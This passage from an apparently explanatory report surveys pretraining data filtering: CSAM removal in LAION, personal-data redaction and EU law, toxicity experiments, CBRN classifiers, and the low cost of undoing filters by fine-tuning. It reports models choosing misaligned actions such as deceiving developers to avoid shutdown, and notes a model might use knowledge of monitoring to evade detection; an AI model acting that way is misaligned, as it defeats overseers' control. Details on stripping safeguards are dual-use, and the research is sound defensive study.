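LAION then removed entries that had both suspicious words in their text and a score above 0.95 from a classifier for unsafe images. This removed about 65 million pairs of links and captions, or nearly 30,000 for every known match. A stricter version, with the threshold at 0.45, removed 176 million. LAION gives the final size as 5.53 billion pairs. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no match had scored lower, but according to its own log, 92 samples from Thiel did. Without the hashes, the filter would have missed those 92.

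LAION's count of 2,236 covers only links and exact copies of files that its partners had already listed. A resized copy or an unreported image would not have matched, so the true total remains unknown. LAION nevertheless calls the count a strict upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of abuse images.

Other people's copies were hard to clean, because a published list of the removed links would have been a directory of child abuse images. LAION's solution was to have the holders compare their copies with Re-LAION-5B and delete any entries missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which entries were illegal, because tens of millions of harmless ones were missing too.

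Other datasets have since turned out to have the same problem. In October 2025, the Canadian centre reported finding abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 pictures that researchers had used to build nudity detectors. More than 120 of the abuse images showed identified victims. A developer should therefore run hash matching on the data that trains its safety filters as well as on the main corpus.

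### What personal-data filters catch and miss

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information about an identifiable person. A corpus with no personal data would have no history, news or names of scientific authors. A policy therefore has to specify which personal data to remove, such as bank details, identity numbers, medical records and the home addresses of private individuals.

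The simplest tools for finding personal data search for patterns. An email address is easy to find because it has an @ sign and a domain. Phone numbers are harder because they look like part numbers, prices and dates. For FineWeb, a large public web corpus from 2024, Hugging Face replaced email addresses and public IP addresses but did not replace phone numbers, because its patterns flagged too many other numbers.

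Trained classifiers can recognise names and other items with no fixed format. *StarCoder* (2023) describes one that the BigCode project built for computer code and measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. It scored above 90 for names, email addresses and IP addresses. Its scores were lower for passwords (73) and for the secret keys that programs use to access online services (57), though both are among the items that could do the most damage if a model repeated them. The developers had only 308 labelled examples of such keys.

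Image filters also miss personal data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong et al., 2025) examined about 0.1% of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. CommonPool's compilers had blurred faces automatically, but the study found more than 800 faces that the software had missed and estimated that there were 102 million missed faces in the whole collection. It also found passports, credit cards and job applications.

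The hardest cases contain nothing that a pattern search can find. For example, the invented sentence "The only dentist in Little Marsh stopped work in March to have treatment for alcoholism" has no name or number, but everyone in the village would know who it was about. Developers could use a language model to look for such passages, and Olmo 3's developers did something close to this with their academic PDFs. This would cost far more than a pattern search, and somebody would still have to measure how often the model was wrong.

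### Blocking a site or redacting a passage

Once a filter finds personal data, the developer can delete the passage, the document or the entire site. Blocking the site is the best choice when it exists to provide personal data. People-search websites, for example, sell addresses, ages and relatives' names, and a page with the address redacted still lists the relatives. Blocking also removes pages where a detector would miss the personal data. But the same records may appear on a site that isn't on the blocklist.

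Redaction suits pages that are useful apart from a few personal details. If a programmer leaves an email address in a code comment, the model developer can replace it with a marker or a made-up address and keep the code. Court judgments are harder to redact because the facts may still identify the family involved after the names are removed, and removing more of the facts eventually makes the judgment useless as a legal text.

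A sensible policy combines the methods by blocking sites that exist to publish private details, dropping documents such as bank statements and medical files, and redacting contact details elsewhere. It should also set a limit on redactions above which the whole document is dropped, because a page with 400 phone numbers may be a leaked customer list, while a page with one is probably a shop's website.

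### European law on personal data in training

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. A company that crawls the web can't ask everyone for consent, so it usually relies on "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted this in principle in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024). The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a conversational assistant, and must need the personal data to pursue it. That interest must also outweigh the rights of the people concerned, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect such use.

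Filtering helps with the last two conditions. If a developer could build the same model with less personal data, it doesn't need the rest. The board also lists measures that can tip the balance in a developer's favour, such as excluding particularly intrusive websites, respecting robots.txt and letting people object before training begins. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis and gave weight to users' ability to opt out and to Meta's assurance that it would exclude identifiers such as names and email addresses.

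The opinion also covers models already built from unlawfully processed data. Regulators can fine the developer and, in serious cases, order it to erase the dataset or even the model. Another company that wants to use the model has to check how it was built, more thoroughly when the risk is higher. If the model is truly anonymous, however, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful.

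The board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. Developers must support a claim of anonymity with documents and tests. This gives them a strong reason to filter well, since a model can't repeat details that weren't in its training data. But a developer whose filter misses a fifth of all medical records can't rely on the filter alone as proof. Individual deletion requests raise further problems, which are better discussed with the rules on keeping data.

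In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would confirm in the law itself that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also ease the rules on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly and Opinion 28/2024 does not cover. A developer that tried to exclude such data but later found some would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in the model's output. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the amendment, and until it becomes law developers have to meet the existing test.

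### Offensive but lawful text

Racist abuse on a public forum is often legal, and a developer may keep it. What counts as illegal varies by country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. China defines illegal content broadly and has a standard that rules out an entire source if too much of it is illegal. Whether to remove offensive but legal text depends on what makes the finished model behave well.

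Several experiments give reasons to doubt that toxic text should be removed from training data, even though models imitate their training text. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results: filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

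Li and colleagues then asked what happens after post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan posts rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and shifts the model away from it as it writes. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one standard test, out of 100.

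| Method | Filtered text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text slightly better in a model trained with 25% 4chan data. With strong steering, automated attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan data, compared with 46%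 for the model trained on filtered text.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to the filtering question. Their models had about a billion weights and trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a frontier corpus. Most of the benefit came from steering, while ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points. Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's. Beyond 10%, the benefit under steering began to shrink. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

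Developers can also keep offensive text and label it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, added a note to training samples stating whether they were toxic, then asked the finished model for non-toxic text. This reduced the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without lowering accuracy on five standard tests. When Li and colleagues tried the method on their own small model, it cut toxicity to 19.0 on the test in the table, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on a second test.

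Maini and colleagues, in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), combined several approaches in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered web text for harmful content, rewrote some harmful passages with context that explained the harm, added examples of refusals and tagged the text that remained harmful. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Training only on the safest text did not achieve this, because the model also needed examples of how to respond to harmful requests. A developer that filters out weapons material and then trains the model to refuse also needs such examples.

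A policy should therefore filter illegal and offensive material separately, with a different threshold for each. For child abuse images, the developer should accept many false removals to catch a few more illegal files, as LAION did. For offensive text, it should train small models on different amounts of such text, put them through the intended post-training, and measure the results before deciding how much to remove. The developer of an open-weight model has reason to remove more, because users could switch off steering like that used in Li and colleagues' experiment, which would leave them with the more toxic of the two models.

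## Building a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

A developer may keep offensive text because a model trained on it can be easier to control. With text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, developers usually aim to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous parts. But much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for legitimate work as well as serious harm. For example, the biology that could help someone build a weapon also helps others develop vaccines.

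To build such a filter, a developer has to define the target, obtain labelled examples, choose a classifier, set its threshold, replace the removed text, and train a model to test whether the filter worked. Developers have published little about how they do this. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, notes that some companies report filtering for safety but that none describes its method, the amount of data it removes or the measured effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment Anthropic published the same month, gives the method and the effect but not the amount of data removed.

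### Defining the target

A rule to remove "weapons information" leaves too much to the judgement of whoever applies it. A usable definition lists categories on both sides of the line, as in this invented example:

| Category | Decision |
|---|---|
| Treaties, news and the history of weapons programmes | Keep |
| Textbook chemistry, biology and nuclear physics | Keep |
| Treatment of patients, and public advice on outbreaks and accidents | Keep |
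| Specialist research that could also help a weapons programme | Experts in each field decide |
| Practical guidance on obtaining, making or using a weapon | Remove |

Most disagreements will concern specialist research. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, had to make a similar distinction when they tried to remove a model's medical knowledge but keep its knowledge of biology. They based their definition of medicine mainly on the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. It includes virology, symptoms and treatments but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. Taking the definition from the test makes the result easy to measure, but the filter will probably also miss anything the test doesn't cover.

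A developer can also define several nested targets and compare them. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Their widest target covered all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, and narrower ones covered only viruses that infect humans or particular pathogens. They trained separate models, each with one of four of these sets removed. In the largest models, filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and predictions for some other families were hardly any worse. A developer should therefore measure each category in its definition separately, because an average can hide a category where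 the filter achieved nothing.

### Getting labelled examples without collecting a hazard

A classifier learns from examples of what to remove and what to keep. Text about weapons is mostly legal to possess, unlike images of child abuse, but a set of the most dangerous examples would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the people who compiled WMDP removed operationally sensitive information from the test before releasing it. The model's answers could still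 contain such information, so a developer that copies this method should restrict access to them and delete them when the work is done.

Generated examples are also tidier than real ones. A generated answer to an exam question stays on its subject, while a dangerous passage on the web may be one paragraph in a long report or a misspelt reply in a forum thread.

The finished classifier also needs protection, because anyone who has it can use it to find and collect weapons material. *RedSage* (2026) used this method to gather training data for a cybersecurity model. It trained a classifier to recognise text about cybersecurity, ran it over a public web corpus, and kept the roughly 13 million documents it found.

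### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried six methods, including two versions of the prompted classifier with different written rules.

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Measures how densely the document mentions items on a list of sensitive names | Lowest |
| FastText | Uses words and word pairs typical of harmful examples | Orders of magnitude below the fine-tuned classifier |
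| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges the document | Low enough to scan the whole corpus |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with written rules | Too high for the whole corpus |

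On the generated documents, the prompted classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96 out of 1, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier to scan the corpus because it was nearly as good and took far less compute. They also read samples of what it flagged, which checked its precision but not its recall, and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove.

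### Why a good classifier still removes mostly harmless text

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents (its false positive rate).

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless documents | About 10 million | About 990 million |

Only about one in every 1,050 removed documents is hazardous, a precision of 0.1%, and the classifier's F1 score on the corpus would be 0.002. On a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but hazardous documents are so rare in the corpus that the harmless documents it removes by mistake far outnumber them. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half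 of the removed documents to be hazardous.

When a filter for weapons material wrongly removes 1% of a corpus, the loss is small compared with what developers discard in their quality filters, but it falls mostly on fields such as toxicology, virology and reactor safety. If a corpus of one billion documents includes 40 million on biology and chemistry, and nearly all of the 10 million wrongly removed documents are among them, the model loses about a quarter of the material it could have learned from in those fields.

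Real filters can remove much more than 1% of a dataset. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targeted a broad range of text related to biological threats, using a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to review them. This removed 8–9% of the dataset, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

A second classifier can recover some of the harmless documents by checking everything the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the filter would lose 100,000 harmless documents instead of 10 million, but it would miss 975 hazardous ones instead of 500. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers will often wrongly flag the same harmless documents.

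Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter that combined their fine-tuned classifier with the prompted one. The prompted classifier had scored best on the generated documents, but the model trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on WMDP than the model trained without filtering. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the generated ones, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. A second check also tends to return hazardous documents to the training data. That could explain why the filter achieved little, but not why the score rose, which may be noise. Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier did not consistently help either, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. Chen and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned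 classifier alone.

F1 scores are still useful. Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, each set to remove 20% of the tokens, and found that those with better scores made better filters. One of their test sets consisted entirely of pages from the web collection they later filtered. A developer should likewise draw its test documents from its own corpus, even if experts have to label them by hand.

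### Replacing the text, retraining and measuring

If a developer removes text and doesn't replace it, the model trains on less data and may do worse at everything. Chen and colleagues avoided this by starting from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of documents. A developer with no spare text can repeat some of the remaining text. Neither method restores the original balance of subjects, so if the filter removed a lot of harmless virology, the replacements should include extra virology that has passed the filter.

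Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on each dataset, and compared them at different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose.

They describe this as a reduction of 33% relative to chance. WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above:

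(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model therefore lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since correct guesses are not knowledge, but it makes a small change look large. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 29 questions in every 1,000. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered one knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The margins of error also matter more after the subtraction. At their extremes, the loss could range from 25% to 41%.

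The experiment shows that a filter can lower a model's score on weapons questions without obvious damage to its other abilities. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because even the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing results on the same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. A developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold with one set of questions and reporting results on another.

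### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, but a single web page often mixes subjects. Rathi and Radford trained their models on educational web pages, and their document classifier labelled 18% of those pages as medical. Only half of the tokens on the flagged pages were medical, yet only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens. Removing the flagged pages would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical passages on the remaining pages.

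Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because models of this size have too little knowledge of weapons for anyone to measure its loss. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses medicine as a stand-in, with a method that adds active suppression to filtering.

Rathi and Radford tested two forms of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still receives each medical token as context for the words that follow, but training ignores its prediction of that token. Removal also ignores the prediction, and replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

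Both forms need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford obtained their first labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Running this process on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less. It processes text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model, ModernBERT-large.

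The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. Rathi and Radford call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Their models span only a 100- to 1,000-fold range of training computation, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained, which makes it less certain.

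Token and document filtering differed much less in their effect on exam results. Both brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance, although the token-filtered models did worse on one of them. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but had no effect on other subjects. The difference was clearer when the models answered ordinary health questions in their own words. The token-filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them described a cold as a lack of heat.

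### Labelling errors and late filtering

Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all of the target material. A large enough model can then still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, but Rathi and Radford found that such filters also made their models worse overall.

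In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing labels by treating half of their data as unlabelled, so the filter let that half through. The filtered models were then as good at predicting text in the fields the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model would be after 85% of its training. A developer that filters its web pages but forgets a licensed archive could get a similar result.

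A developer can't wait until midtraining to start filtering, even though that stage has far less text to scan. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, the filter was about ten times less effective.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective in larger models. So did Roland and colleagues, whose models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and Maiwald and colleagues, who studied protein models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model gains more from specialist text, so it loses more when that text is missing. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

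### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The experiments on toxic text suggested that a model must be trained on harmful material before it can learn to handle it well. Rathi and Radford found that whether this holds depends on how the developer filters. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

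They think this is because a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, because insults are made of words that the model has also seen in harmless sentences. But a token-filtered model can't distinguish well between unfamiliar subjects. Small token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filtered out both chemical and nuclear weapons material might therefore be able to train the model to refuse questions about either, but not to follow different rules for each.

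### Cyber-attacks and other targets

The same procedure can target other kinds of knowledge. Roland and colleagues removed research papers on cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics from the training data of models with 800 million weights. They identified most papers by their source or subject category, so they did not need a classifier. But much practical knowledge about cyber-attacks is in code, bug reports and forum posts, which rarely have such labels.

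Cyber-attack skills also overlap with ordinary programming. O'Brien, who has worked on several filtering experiments, has asked whether developers can remove knowledge of attacks without making a model worse at programming unrelated to security. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could write or attack software, so their results don't answer O'Brien's question. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted skills overlap heavily.

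Some researchers think withholding hacking skills from models is a mistake. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers can take an open-weight model, remove its safety training and use it against systems that were once not worth attacking. Defenders would then need models that can find the same weaknesses first. The argument is strong against safeguards that attackers can easily remove, but it less clearly applies to knowledge that a model never learned. Even so, a defender who can only get a filtered model is worse off.

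As a compromise, Roland and colleagues propose adding a small module to the model for each sensitive field and directing most of what the model learns from that field into its module. The developer can then, for example, switch the cybersecurity module on for vetted defenders and off for everyone else. One training run produces every version, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. The modules also worked better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. Switching them off left the model with the equivalent of 60% of normal training in the removed fields, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the modules still work after post-training.

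*Mark, Don't Erase* goes further and leaves the knowledge in the model. Hazardous passages in the training data carry a special marker, and the model learns to produce such content only after the marker and to refuse without it. The developer's software inserts the marker, so users can't type it themselves. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of training in general, because the model still acquires the harmful knowledge and a clever prompt might bring it out. The objection is decisive for an open-weight model, since users control the software that inserts the marker.

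A filter can remove any material its owner defines as harmful, not only material on weapons. *Position* (2026), a paper on censorship, argues that keyword filters can remove particular historical events from a model's knowledge, and that classifiers can remove more abstract viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence the models of developers who use it without knowing what was removed. A developer can guard against misuse of its own filter by requiring approval for each new target and recording who approved it.

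### Text about AI misbehaviour

Some researchers worry that models learn how to behave from stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion weights. They used keyword lists to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter. For two other models, they left the corpus unfiltered and added about 1% generated text in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

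The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The researchers had generated the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety, but wrote the added text to match only the scenarios from articles. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

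| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, including on textbook scenarios that the added text did not cover. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model was therefore only slightly better than chance, and the text about AI behaving badly did little more than remove its slight preference for the aligned action. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so the experiment can't show whether filtering helped by removing negative portrayals or by removing nearly all discussion of AI.

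Post-training narrowed but did not eliminate the differences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about AI behaving badly now did better than the unfiltered one, much as the models trained on 4chan posts became less toxic after treatment. Good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four points, while filtering lowered them by about one. Developers can also add the good examples only in the last 1% of training, which brought the rate of misaligned choices down to 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout.

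Choosing between two written options is very different from acting badly in a real task, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies the same question in agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. The benefits did not extend broadly to tests of scheming, and documents about misaligned AI often helped as much as documents about well-behaved AI. This suggests that much of the effect may come from familiarizing the model with the subject before post-training. If so, a developer that removes material on the subject could make post-training harder.

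The case for filtering is stronger for technical text on how developers test and monitor their models. A model trained on descriptions of how developers inspect its reasoning, or set traps to catch misbehaviour, might use them to avoid detection. Rathi and Radford, and Tice and colleagues, suggest that developers could filter such text, but neither group tested a filter aimed specifically at it.

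## How well the removal of weapons material holds up

Filtering weapons material out of the training data can lower a model's score on weapons questions at release, but the score may not stay low. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, including text on the subject the developer removed. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the lost ability. The published measurements seem to conflict. Data filtering has outlasted safeguards added after training, yet reversing it may cost less than $100 in computing.

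### *Deep Ignorance*

The main evidence on language models comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published in August 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by a 50-billion-token annealing stage with more instructions and specialist material. One model trained on unfiltered data. The others had the same design and token count but trained on filtered data, so differences between the models should come from the filter.

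To build the filter, the team had a language model extract about 6,000 telltale terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document with two or more of these terms. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones, which took only 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. But for the pretraining data the team used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents. They used the classifier only on the annealing data, and only in the version called the weak filter, where it reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The results below therefore mostly show the effect of a crude word search that the team deliberately set to remove too much.

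The team measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, which cover harmless facts that someone would need before learning the dangerous ones. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by picking the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test of 1,076 questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and recorded the probability it assigned to each.

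The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on the first test, though slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The paper reports no visible loss on general tests, but EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* reports that the strong filter, which used the word list alone throughout, slightly lowered scores on one of them, MMLU.

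Circuit breaking was slightly stronger than filtering in the first test, but it held up less well when the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). It failed early, as earlier safeguards of this kind had done, usually within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' scores also rose, but they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's at the end. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also made circuit breaking fail, but had no effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a post-training safeguard, but would not undo the effect of filtering this way.

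Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one. Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves its ability to use information it is given. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

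The team also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having Claude rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and adding the results to the annealing data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to help them guess.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests why filtering works here when it did so little for toxic text. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. A technical fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that has never seen them can't easily work it out. This hypothesis fits both sets of results, but it may fit less well as models improve, because a strong enough model might work out missing facts from textbook science. The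 models in this experiment were too weak to test that. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full biology test, and never turned any of the models into assistants.

### What it costs to reverse a filter

In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost of undoing filtering in protein models. Filtering had hurt their larger models most, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. For the largest, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was tiny compared with the gain on viral ones.

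The missing knowledge was even easier to restore in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarises a study of the model by Scale AI, Princeton and others. In that study, 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100, made the model about as good at predicting the missing viruses as at predicting harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. The model seems to have had some of the knowledge before any fine-tuning, since signals in its hidden layers already predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a protein model trained on unfiltered data.

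That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two models differ in much more than their filters and no unfiltered Evo 2 exists. The predictions were also poor. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and measured effects, where 1 would be perfect, and consider this far too low for reliable misuse. An easily reversed filter does little harm if the restored model is still too inaccurate to be of much use.

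Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about $50. The table compares the cases. Its costs for the two smaller protein models and for Evo 2 are converted from compute time at $4 an hour.

| Model | Weights | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 150 million | $1–1.50 | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Protein model | 650 million | $14–15 | Matched the unfiltered model |
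| Protein model | 3 billion | $47–79 | Matched the unfiltered model |
| Evo 2 | 7 billion | Under $4 | Predicted missing viruses about as well as harmless sequences |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | About $50 | Improved, but stayed below the unfiltered model |

Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps in the last row as enough to recover the lost performance, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. But the filtered models had not caught up when the experiment ended, so $50 paid for only part of the recovery. The estimate also assumes that the 17 hours on two chips that *Deep Ignorance* reports covered all four of its runs. If each run took that long, the price would be about $170. The attack would still be affordable after either correction.

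Maiwald and colleagues suggest that reversal could become expensive for much larger models, because the cost rose with each increase in size. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, it rose roughly in line with size. If that continued, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would stop a curious student but not an organised group. It is also unclear whether language models follow the same trend, because recovery required a growing share of the original training as the protein models got larger, but Rathi and Radford had found otherwise in language models.

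### Why a filter can be both resistant and cheap to undo

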